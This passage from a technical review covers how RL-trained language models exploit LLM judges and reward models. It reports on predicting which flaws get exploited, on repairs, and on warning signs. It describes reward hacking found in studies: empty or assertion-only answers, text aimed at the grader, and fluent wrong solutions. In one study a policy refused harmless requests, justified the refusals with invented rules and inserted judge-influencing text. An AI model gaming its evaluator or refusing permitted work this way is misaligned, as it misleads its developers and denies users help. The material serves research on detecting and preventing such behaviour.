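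$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $\pi$ is the starting policy and the variance is over its answers to one prompt. In the Moon example the second judge's variance is 400 times smaller, so its minimum time is about seven times longer. The limit applies to true quality as well as to the judge's score.

They tested this on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model as the gold judge. They trained five judges on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset, and made a sixth by compressing the gold judge's scores without changing their order. The sixth judge was therefore perfectly accurate, but its variance was only 0.11, against 0.31 to 0.63 for the others, and training with it raised gold scores much more slowly than training with less accurate judges. After one pass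 through the data, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The correlation with accuracy is probably negative largely because of the one artificial judge. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

A judge with high reward variance can still be exploited. In a separate comparison of public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in that model's own score, but the model was inaccurate and the gold score didn't rise with it. The best judge also differed from policy to policy. In the main experiment, training on some imperfect judges beat training directly on the gold judge for the first pass or two, but with longer training their gold scores levelled off sooner and could fall.

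The main runs used RLOO, which compares each score with the average of the others in its group. GRPO also divides by the spread of scores within the group, so the second judge's narrow scores wouldn't slow training but would make it more sensitive to noise.

### Which errors matter early in training

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out which of a judge's errors change the course of training. They analyse a simple policy that has a separate adjustable number, or logit, for each answer. Training changes the logit of answer $y$ at the rate

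$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average score. An answer gains ground quickly only if the policy already produces it fairly often and the judge scores it above average. It follows that two kinds of error are mostly harmless: a wrong score that is still below the average, unless the answer was one of the best, and a wrong score for a very improbable answer. Some errors even help. If a policy often writes mediocre answers, scoring them too low can stop it from settling on them.

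The longer training runs, the less a flaw's improbability protects against it. In Shang and colleagues' proof, the probability that counts as safely small shrinks exponentially with training time. This fits the earlier calculation, in which ideal training run to its end could amplify a one-in-a-million flaw.

They also adjusted the usual accuracy measure to ignore or discount harmless errors. The adjusted versions usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, but some correlations were still weak.

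### Predicting the first flaw a policy exploits

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether developers can tell before training which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit first. Their forecast was exposure, measured as the expected number of rewarded flawed answers per training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per step, $\hat p$ is the flaw's propensity, meaning the share of the starting policy's answers that contain it, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that flaw.

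The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was trained with GRPO on math problems with whole-number answers. Seven language models served as judges, each comparing the policy's answer with a reference answer. The gold judge, which was hidden from the policy, was a program that checked the final number. Each run lasted 300 steps, with 256 answers per step and no KL penalty.

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 types of flawed response that some judges had accepted in earlier work. None contains any mathematics. They include meaningless output, bare assertions that the answer is correct, the same assertions in another language or wrapped in formatting code, text addressed to the grader, and the opening of a solution with no solution after it.

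Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model had any of the 14 flaws, an exposure below 0.03 even for a judge that accepts all of them. The experimenters therefore planted the flaws before each run by replacing some of 2,000 correct answers from the policy with flawed ones and fine-tuning the policy on the result. Each flaw made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 per cent of the examples, and the percentages rotated so that every flaw appeared at all three levels across three starting policies. This changed the policy's propensity to produce a flaw while a judge's false-positive rate for that flaw stayed the same, which separates the two factors.

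They measured the false-positive rate by submitting a typical example of each flaw to the judge on 471 problems, and the propensity by sampling 4,000 answers from each fine-tuned policy on each set of training problems. They recorded the exposures before training, and counted a flaw as exploited once its share of accepted wrong answers had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two successive evaluations.

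The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the main experiment's 36 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. That flaw also had the highest false-positive rate in 6 runs and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 runs it had neither.

In a harder test, they planted only two flaws at a time, which together made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the examples. They chose pairs of flaws for which exposure and one of its two factors predicted different winners. Exposure correctly predicted the winner in all six runs.

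### A worked example with three flaws

In a hypothetical example, a policy writes 256 answers per step and the judge rewards three flaws. The judge accepts 21 per cent of all the policy's answers on hard prompts and 64 per cent on easy prompts, both typical figures in the exposure study. For simplicity, each flaw is equally common, and equally likely to pass, on both kinds of prompt.

| Flaw | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Push, hard prompts | Push, easy prompts |
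|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2% | 63% | 1.94 | +3.2 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.3% | 90% | 0.69 | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| C | 4.0% | 13% | 1.33 | −2.0 | −10.9 |

Exposure predicts that the policy will exploit flaw A first, even though B fools the judge most easily and the policy produces C most often. In the study's main runs, no flaw with an exposure below 1.92 took over within 300 steps, so A's exposure is barely high enough for a takeover in that time. A formula that Lyu and colleagues fitted to their runs predicts that A will take over at about step 142, with a 90 per cent window from step 76 to step 266.

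The last two columns take account of the competition. GRPO rewards an answer for beating its group, so accepting a flaw helps it only if the judge accepts it more often than the average answer. If $q$ is the judge's overall acceptance rate, the push on a flaw per step is roughly

$$N\,\hat p\;\frac{\mathrm{FPR} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

Flaw C has a fairly high exposure of 1.33, but the judge accepts it only 13 per cent of the time, so training discourages it even on hard prompts. A version of this score without the factor $N$ also identified all 12 winners and was better than exposure at predicting which flaws would never become common.

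The push also explains why hard prompts matter. If the judge accepts only one answer in a group of eight, that answer has an advantage of 2.5. If it accepts five, each has an advantage of 0.7. Lyu and colleagues compared hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, with easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of 21 seeded runs on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy ones. On easy problems, honest answers earn the reward often enough that exploiting a flaw like A brings no extra benefit.

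### A more accurate judge that was easier to exploit

One of the seven judges is a version of another with extra training in checking mathematics answers. On 1,000 of the policy's own answers, half of them correct, the specialized judge was 97.9 per cent accurate and the original 93.3 per cent. But on hard problems, the policy exploited the specialized judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

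The specialized judge accepted two of the planted flaws on 63 and 61 per cent of problems, compared with 13 and 37 per cent for the original judge. The accuracy test did not reveal this because answers with these flaws rarely appear in ordinary samples. A less accurate judge can also be harder to exploit. A checker with only half a billion parameters accepted each flaw on at most 0.4 per cent of problems, and no policy exploited it.

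Three control runs paired the judge that was most vulnerable overall with a policy that had no planted flaws, and showed no exploitation in 300 steps. In another run without planted flaws, only 5 of 76,800 answers had any of the 14 flaws. A high false-positive rate therefore did no harm while the policy's propensity to produce the flaws stayed near zero. Applying the timing formula to the original model's natural exposure gives more than 11,000 steps, but the data don't support extrapolating that far.

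Blocking a single flaw did little to stop the policy from exploiting the judge. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues used a program to reject the flaw the policy had exploited before, and the policy exploited another one only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original run. In two other runs, they blocked the flaw with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same flaw as in the original run. Predictions recorded in advance were right about which flaw the policy would exploit in three of the four runs.

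Exposure predicts only the first takeover. In six runs another flaw took over later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the flaw that took over first. In three of those runs, all with two planted flaws, the later flaw had a starting exposure of only 0.89 to 1.46. Once flaw A fills most of a group, the average acceptance rate approaches 63 per cent, and only a flaw accepted more often than that, such as B at 90 per cent, can still spread. So a developer shouldn't ignore a flaw just because a more common one will take over first.

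The risk of training against a judge may also depend on whether the same flaw can be exploited on many prompts. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) keeps the false-positive rate fixed and varies how many prompts share the same wrongly accepted answer. This sharing can either suppress or amplify reward hacking, so two judges with the same false-positive rate may not be equally risky.

### Ordinary wrong answers need no planting

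Although the control runs showed no exploitation, a judge's flaws can be dangerous even without contaminated fine-tuning, as *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) shows. Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, again with GRPO and no KL penalty. This time, the judges read a proposed solution and assessed whether its final answer was correct without seeing a reference answer.

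The policies learned to write fluent wrong solutions without anyone planting flaws. Of 220 accepted wrong answers examined in detail, 127 first went wrong in setting up the problem and 54 in the arithmetic. The next table gives results for the smaller policy with five of the judges. AUC is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, measured before training.

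| Judge | AUC | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy, before and at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 33% → 21% |

Exposure can explain the difference between the two studies. About 78 per cent of the smaller policy's sampled answers were wrong early in training. At that rate, the weakest judge in the table would accept about 90 wrong answers per 256, and the strongest about 32, compared with fewer than 0.03 for the unplanted flaws. The comparison is loose because these judges gave graded scores, and "accepted" means passing a threshold that 80 per cent of correct answers pass. Still, plausible mistakes are far more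 common than empty assertions, and a judge without a reference answer has much more trouble detecting them.

Wang also asked whether exploitation depends on the judge's own ability or on the gap between the judge's ability and the policy's, measured as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. Wang used 12 combinations of judge and policy so that different judges could be compared at similar gaps.

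The final depth of exploitation was more strongly correlated with the judge's AUC (−0.69, 95 per cent interval −0.94 to −0.14) than with the gap (−0.30, with an interval that included zero). In one comparison planned in advance, the 0.5-billion policy with the 3-billion judge had a larger gap than the 1.5-billion policy with the 7-billion judge. If a larger gap protected against exploitation, exploitation should have come no sooner in the first pair, but it came 3.5 times sooner. Even so, 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it was about as good at the problems, so the study hardly tests the case where the policy is clearly stronger than the judge.

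No combination gained more than 4 percentage points in average accuracy on problems held out from training. In a control with correct rewards from the gold checker, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges were limiting what that policy learned. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points in the control, which is within the margin of error, so the evidence against the judges is the sharp falls in the table rather than that policy's failure to improve under them.

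Wang then looked for a better predictor than AUC. The most promising of eight candidates measured how steeply correctness rises with the judge's score. A blind test on three new judges was inconclusive because, although the candidate ordered two of the three pairs correctly and AUC ordered all three correctly, a random predictor would also get all three right one time in six. The last three rows of the table show that judges of similar size also differed widely, so a judge's size is not a good substitute for measuring it directly.

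### Comparing two judges on the same samples

Exposure suits a flaw that is either present or absent. For features that come in degrees, such as length, the corresponding measure is covariance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, use it to predict what happens when a developer replaces or edits a reward model. If $f$ is a feature and $\Delta r$ is the new score minus the old one, the expected change in the feature is

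$$\Delta s \approx \kappa\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}(f, \Delta r)\big]$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant fitted to past runs. Suppose four answers to one prompt have 100, 150, 150 and 200 words, and an edit changes their scores by −0.1, 0, 0 and +0.1. The covariance is 2.5, and its positive sign predicts longer answers.

The measure is closely related to exposure. For a judge that only accepts or rejects, the covariance between having a flaw and being accepted is $\hat p\,(\mathrm{FPR} - q)$, which is the push formula without the $N$ or the scaling by spread.

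Wang and colleagues changed how much a reward model valued headers, lists, closing summaries and suggested resources, then ran 54 training runs from six starting policies. Before training, they forecast each change in the policies' answers from 16 answers to each of 200 prompts. After they excluded two edits that sent answer length out of control, the forecast had the same sign for all six policies in 20 cases, and the direction was correct in all 20. The forecast explained 82 per cent of the change after 200 steps. A simpler forecast, based on the value the reward model put on each listed feature, explained 50 per cent, mainly because it missed changes in length.

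The same calculation can forecast the gap between the judge's score and a gold score, which is closer to what developers want to know. It ranked the edits accurately over the first 30 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the ranking of the deliberate edits had reversed, though the ranking of three ordinary upgrades held. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the covariance at a later checkpoint, some incentives had grown or changed sign. A forecast from the starting policy is therefore useful early in a run but needs to be repeated as training continues.

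### How far the evidence extends

The two exploitation studies trained policies with at most 1.5 billion parameters for a few hundred steps, on mathematics problems with a single right answer. For open-ended requests, no program can act as the gold judge, and what counts as a false positive is partly a matter of opinion. A much more capable policy may also find flaws in the judge that nobody has listed.

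The planted flaws are another limitation, because in the main exposure runs they replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than any developer would knowingly allow. The runs with two planted flaws were closer to realistic contamination, and in those the takeovers happened earlier than predicted, at 62 to 73 per cent of the predicted step. The predicted ranking was more accurate than the predicted timing. The threshold of 1.92 applies to a particular policy, batch size and run length, so a developer with another set-up would have to find a new one.

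Some of the tested weaknesses are also disappearing. Of two judges released in 2026, one accepted essentially only one type of planted flaw, and the other accepted each type on at most 1.5 per cent of problems. Passing a test of old flaws is therefore weak evidence that a judge will reject new ones.

### An order for the tests

The tests that need little compute come first, so that weak judges are eliminated before anyone trains a policy. Lyu and colleagues' judge audits took about 12 hours on one modest GPU, while their main experiment took about 175 hours on a larger one.

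1. Fix the starting policy, the training prompts, the judge's instructions and the program that reads its verdicts. Then sample answers exactly as training will, for example 16 to each of 250 prompts. Unreadable verdicts should count as rejections. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes an automatic optimizer that replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The system gave every unreadable verdict a middling default score, the measured error fell, and the useless rubric won.

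2. Compare the judge with gold labels on these answers. For judges with graded scores, AUC is a reasonable summary. The false-positive rate needs separate figures for hard and easy prompts. If two candidates are close, the one trained from the policy's own lineage and on similar prompts is the safer choice.

3. Measure how much the scores vary among answers to the same prompt, and score a few hundred answers twice. If repeated scores of one answer differ as much as the scores of different answers, GRPO will mostly amplify noise.

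4. Read the winners. A flaw in 1 per cent of answers that the judge always ranks first will appear in about 37 of the 250 best-of-16 winners, but in only two or three of 250 random answers. This is the cheapest way to find flaws that nobody thought to list, and it uses samples that already exist.

5. Calculate the exposure of every flaw found so far and of the published types, using hard prompts. Wahi's canary cases, which no honest answer can pass, are useful here because anything the judge accepts on them is a false positive. A flaw that never appears in 4,000 samples has an exposure of at most about 0.19 at 256 answers per step, with 95 per cent confidence. Ordinary wrong answers belong on the list too.

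6. Fix the flaws with the largest exposures, by repairing the judge or by removing the behaviour from the fine-tuning data, and calculate again. After any change to the judge, the covariance between the score change and features such as length shows where the policy is likely to move next.

7. Run short pilots with a hidden gold judge, and write down beforehand which flaw should appear first and when. The training judge's score can't stand in for the gold judge. In a small experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the score rose while correctness fell, because the checker read only the last two digits of each answer. Sampled accuracy can mislead as well. In one of Wang's judge-strength combinations it rose by 23 points in 50 steps, but accuracy barely moved when the policy gave its most probable answer, so the policy had mostly become more consistent.

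8. Repeat steps 2 to 6 on a checkpoint from the pilots, since the policy now writes different answers. Several pilots are better than one, but even three clean runs are modest evidence. If a third of all runs with a judge collapse, three in a row will miss the problem 30 per cent of the time.

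## Keeping a judge reliable during online training

Even a judge that passes these tests has been tested only on answers from the starting policy and a few pilot runs. A full run may last a thousand steps or more, and any step can lead the policy to produce answers that the judge overrates. The developer needs a way to detect this and repair the judge, and enough machines to score every answer without delaying training.

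### Judges that reason before scoring

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, tested whether a judge stays more reliable if it writes out its reasoning before scoring an answer. The gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce those scores.

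The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, a step known as distillation. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

$$1 - \frac{(\hat s - s)^2}{81}$$

where $\hat s$ is the judge's score and $s$ the gold judge's. An unreadable score earned −1. This second stage mostly fixed formatting, reducing malformed outputs from between 5 and 10 per cent to under 1 per cent.

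Liu and colleagues then used these judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, running GRPO for up to 1,200 steps without a KL penalty. To reduce ties, they averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. For example, if a judge assigned 60% probability to a score of 8 and 40% to a 9, the response received 8.4.

The table compares how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on a fixed test set with how training later went. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

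| Judge | Agreement | Gold judge's scores for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then fall steeply |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Rise, then fall steeply |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Rise, then fall steeply |
| 8B, distilled, short reasoning | 79.9 | Severe reward hacking |
| 8B, distilled, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Better, but below long reasoning on average |
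| 4B, distilled, long reasoning | 85.9 | Keep rising to a high level |
| 8B, distilled, long reasoning | 89.3 | Keep rising to a high level |

Every policy trained on a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their scores from the gold judge fell. A larger judge raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall, but didn't prevent it. Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty at four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1 with the 14-billion-parameter judge, and none prevented the fall.

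Agreement on the test set would have been a poor guide to these results. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge more closely than the distilled 4-billion-parameter judge did, but of the two, only the larger judge produced policies that collapsed. Reasoning alone was not enough to keep a judge reliable. Policies trained on a distilled 1.7-billion-parameter judge also declined, though less severely, and an untuned Qwen3-4B that reasoned before scoring gave high rewards for little improvement.

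### When the stronger judge is deceived too

Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers from the Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the distilled 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy consistently refused harmless requests, justified the refusals with an invented rule, and added text meant to influence the judge. Both the training judge and the gold judge gave these answers high scores, so the training looked successful until someone read the answers.

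The judging prompt already included a warning about answers written to win a high score. Liu and colleagues rewrote it several times, adding rules against this pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6 per cent on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2. The deception was less effective on hard technical requests, where the policy scored 39.1. A second Llama policy, trained on a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8 on creative writing and 86.2 on the technical requests. It used a related method, adding invented requirements that GPT-4.1 tended to treat as the user's own.

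A likely explanation is that distillation passed on the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning. Training pushes a policy to exploit its judge's errors. This lowers the gold judge's scores if it doesn't share those errors, as happened with the non-reasoning judges, but raises them if it does. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but it fits their finding that access to the gold judge's reasoning was essential for high gold scores.

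A fall in a stronger judge's scores is therefore good evidence of reward hacking, but a rise is weak evidence of quality, especially if the stronger judge trained the weaker one. Using a judge from outside the training process doesn't remove this problem, since GPT-4.1 was also deceived. GPT-4.1 comes from the same developer as gpt-oss-120b, so a model from another family might have done better. Both models date from 2025, and newer judges may detect these particular answers.

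Gold scores increased slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, so a 500-step pilot would have shown only modest, plausible progress.

### Repairing a judge with examples of what fooled it

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) began with a failed training run. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 30,000 questions, and the judge was the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which compared each answer with a reference solution. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence surged, despite a KL penalty of 0.01. On 5,000 separate questions, 94 per cent of its answers were the same short phrase, which introduced a solution but didn't give one. The judge marked about 90 per cent of the answers correct.

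Zhao and colleagues then tried ten empty answers of this kind, some of them a single punctuation mark, on a range of judges and five sets of questions. The 72-billion-parameter judge accepted them 67 per cent of the time on average. GPT-4o accepted 15 per cent, and 54 per cent in its worst combination of phrase and question set. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined low false-positive rates with good accuracy, while those with 32 and 72 billion accepted more empty answers. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the larger models solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference solution with their own answer instead of the policy's.

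To repair the judge, the researchers took 20,000 questions from an existing training set of 160,000 labelled answers, had GPT-4o-mini write solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each. These sentences introduce a solution without solving anything, so the researchers labelled them all "incorrect". Fine-tuning on the combined 180,000 examples produced the repaired judges.

| Judge | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst case |
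|---|---|---|
| 7B, before fine-tuning | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| 7B, fine-tuned on the original 160,000 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| 7B, with 20,000 added negatives | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| 32B, with 20,000 added negatives | 0.8% | 5.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning as a judge fixed most of the problem, and adding negative examples fixed most of the rest. The negative examples hardly changed accuracy on normal answers. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored 94.5 per cent on an answer-checking benchmark with them and 95.0 per cent without them.

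The remaining rate of 5.4 per cent is a smaller problem than the repair's narrow coverage. Under GRPO, such a flaw could spread only on prompts where the judge rejects nearly everything. But the added negatives are all opening sentences, so they don't train the judge on fluent solutions that contain a mistake. Zhao and colleagues also searched 1.5 million sentences for phrases similar to the ones they knew, and GPT-4o accepted some of the new ones on up to half of a set of school maths problems. They reported no training run with a repaired judge, so their work doesn't show how long one would stay reliable as the policy keeps exploring new outputs.

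For some tasks, an easier fix is to leave the question out of the judge's prompt. With only the answer and the reference solution in the prompt, the 72-billion-parameter judge's acceptance of empty answers fell from 88 per cent to zero on school maths and from 79 to 3 per cent on harder maths. It fell only from 62 to 50 per cent on general reasoning questions, where the judge often needs the question.

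### Retraining the judge once, or throughout

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, ran the missing experiment with a different kind of judge, a reward model trained on about 30,000 comparisons based on clinical psychologists' annotations. It judged a policy that acted as a counsellor. The first run revealed 20 undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, so they built about 15,000 new pairs in which the preferred answer had none of the habits and the rejected answer had at least one. They then retrained the reward model on the old and new pairs and started again.

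The policy exploited the new reward model as well. An outside benchmark score rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing, and the policy's habits were mostly different from those in the first run. The two reward models were almost equally accurate on the test set, at 78.5 and 78.6 per cent. The preferred answers also had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, which may have weakened the repair by passing many of the old model's preferences to the new one.

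Updating the judge throughout training has a better record. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained small policies on maths with a reward model that saw the reference answer, and updated that model at every step. For each problem, a checking program picked one of the policy's answers that it recognized as correct. An assistant model rewrote that answer to reach a wrong result, and the program confirmed the error. The reward model then trained on the pair using the Bradley-Terry formula.

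The program suits this role because it rarely accepts a wrong answer, even though it misses many correct ones. In a preliminary test, 345 of the 360 answers it accepted were correct, but it missed 204 of the 549 correct answers.

With a frozen reward model, training collapsed at around step 120. The reward model's average score jumped to nearly 1.0, and the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 54.9 per cent before training to 38.9 per cent at the end. With the updated reward model, the policy finished at 58.0 per cent. The reward model's own benchmark accuracy stayed within half a point of 89.7 per cent throughout, so here too a static test would not have shown the important difference between the frozen and updated versions.

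The result is of limited use to developers who already have such a program. Using the program alone as the judge gave 57.5 per cent, only half a point less, without training a second model or generating wrong answers. Joint updating would be most valuable for open-ended requests, but no program can supply the correct examples for these. Wolf and colleagues' simulation suggests that fresh human labels can replace the program. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that outside human preferences remain necessary because a model that supplies its own rewards tends to exploit them. It also warns that a judge and policy updated together may settle into a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

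### Adding penalties during the run

Baldo and colleagues' main proposal leaves the reward model alone and subtracts penalties from its score:

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of active penalties that } y \text{ triggers})$$

Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers and looks for undesirable habits that training is reinforcing. It can add one penalty at a time to a list, and only for a habit that appears in answers to at least two prompts. A smaller model checks every new answer against the whole list in one pass. Penalties that no sampled answer triggers drop off the list.

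On the counselling benchmark, the policy trained on the reward model alone peaked at 3.69 and finished at 3.37, while the policy trained with added penalties peaked at 3.92 and finished at 3.80. In creative writing, the final scores were 54.8 without penalties and 60.5 with them. GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also graded the counselling benchmark, which could have biased the result in favour of the penalties, but another developer's model also graded the two runs and ranked them the same way.

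This method can't prevent a flaw from appearing, because the model can write a penalty for a habit only after the habit has spread to several answers. The model also has to recognize the habit as bad, and the deceptive refusals in the Meta and Yale study cast doubt on whether it will. A bad penalty can also do harm. *HarnessRL* (2026), which revises a grading rubric during training, guards against this by using separate model calls to propose and accept each change. Before adopting a change, the system regrades recorded answers, and a change aimed at a spurious criterion has to lower their score.

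### Several judges at once

An ensemble combines the scores of several judges in the hope that a policy can't fool all of them with one answer. Suppose three judges score answers to the Moon question. All three give the correct explanation a 6 and the shadow answer a 4, until the policy adds an invented endorsement.

| Judges fooled by the endorsement | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
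| None | 4 | 4 |
| One, which gives 8 | 5.3 | 4 |
| Two, which give 8 | 6.7 | 4 |
| All three | 8 | 8 |

With three judges, averaging the scores keeps the correct answer ahead if one judge overrates a wrong answer, and taking the lowest score keeps it ahead even if two do. But taking the lowest score also rejects more good answers. If each judge independently rejects 10 per cent of good answers, all three accept only 73 per cent. Neither rule corrects a bias that all three judges share.

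Whether an ensemble is worth the expense therefore depends on how often its judges make the same errors. Baldo and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, who state in its subtitle that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Eisenstein and colleagues explain that reward models in an ensemble tend to make similar mistakes, especially when they come from the same pretrained model. An ensemble of the Qwen judge, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 would probably have accepted many of the deceptive answers above.

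Asking one judge several times takes fewer resources but is even less dependable. Zhao and colleagues had judges reason step by step and took a majority vote over five verdicts. The 72-billion-parameter judge then accepted 51 per cent of empty answers, down from 67, while the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 40 per cent, up from 13. The experiment changed the reasoning and the voting together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. Still, repeated votes can only cancel errors that vary from one verdict to the next.

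Liu and colleagues list ensembles among the remedies that future work should try, but they did not run any. On their hardware, an ensemble of three reasoning judges would need twelve machines, in addition to the four that the policy uses.

### Gradient regularization

Gradient regularization changes how the policy learns and leaves the judge as it is. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the idea that many exploits are narrow peaks in the judge's score. A wrong answer with odd formatting might fool the judge, for example, while nearly the same answer without it fails. If true quality changes only gradually between similar answers, a sudden peak in the judge's score must be an error. They therefore train the policy to maximize

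$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\big\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\big\|^2$$

where $J$ is the average score from the judge, $\nabla_\theta J$ measures how steeply that average changes as the policy's parameters change, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term steers the policy away from steep places. To estimate it, the method computes the gradient once as usual and again after a tiny shift in the parameters, reusing the same answers and scores.

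The clearest results come from school maths, where a program measured true accuracy while a small language model that was given the right answer acted as judge.

| Training of the 1.5B policy | True accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5% |
| Judge, no penalty | 1.9% |
| Judge, KL penalty | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient regularization | 67.8% |
| Program as judge, no penalty | 72.9% |

On general requests, a 3-billion-parameter policy won 59 per cent of comparisons when trained with gradient regularization and 53 per cent when trained with a KL penalty. This evidence is weaker because GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and graded the results.

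The added training time is small. In one experiment, each policy update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so a step became only about 1 per cent longer. Developers also need several trial runs to find a suitable $\gamma$.

The proof behind gradient regularization assumes continuous actions, so it doesn't strictly apply to text. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method may favour a flat region where the judge is wrong. Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run probably ended in such a region. If a judge accepts nearly the same empty answer on almost every question, the scores barely differ and the gradient is small. Gradient regularization takes little enough compute to try on any run, but it can't replace checks on the answers.

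### What the judge costs to run

In the Meta and Yale study, the policy trained on four machines with eight A100 GPUs each, and the reasoning judge ran on another four. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or 7,680 GPU-hours, half of them for judging. Training the judge beforehand took roughly another 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours, based on the reported times.

Reasoning accounts for much of the expense of running the judge. The 8-billion-parameter judge wrote about 980 tokens before each verdict at its longest reasoning setting, 200 at the medium setting and 43 at the shortest. The shorter settings cost less but led to more reward hacking.

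Comparing answers in pairs takes far more computation than scoring them one at a time. A group of eight answers requires 8 scores but 28 pairwise comparisons, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the group size. Liu and colleagues found that pairwise training took about six times as long on the same machines. At that rate, their 120-hour run would take a month. The pairwise judge agreed with the gold judge on 94.8 per cent of fixed test pairs, but the policy trained with it also learned to deceive.

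A slow judge delays training only if the policy has to wait for it. Baldo and colleagues used a large model to write penalties in the background while training continued with the existing list, and a smaller, faster model for the work needed on every answer.

### Warning signs

Most failures described so far left traces in the training logs or the answers, although each sign has a blind spot.

| Sign | Example | When it fails |
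|---|---|---|
| The judge's score rises while a separate check stalls or falls | In one of Wang's runs, the judge's acceptance of held-out answers rose from 57 to 91 per cent while accuracy fell from 33 to 25 | The check shares the judge's errors |
| The judge's score jumps, or nears its maximum | Hong and colleagues' frozen judge reached nearly 1.0, while the updated one stayed around 0.5 | Exploitation grows slowly |
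| The same wording appears on unrelated prompts | About 60 per cent of replies from Baldo and colleagues' counsellor came to open with the same word | The policy varies its wording |
| Answer length or KL divergence changes sharply | Zhao and colleagues' policy fell below 30 tokens per answer | The flaw fits into normal answers |
| The gradient norm rises | Ackermann and colleagues saw this as true accuracy began to fall | The judge is wrong over a wide, flat region |

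Length is a particularly weak sign of plausible mistakes. In one of Wang's settings, the wrong answers that fooled the judge averaged 186 tokens, and the other answers averaged 183. Repetition can also appear outside the answers. Baldo and colleagues' story-writing policy also became repetitive in its written reasoning, which the reward model never scored.

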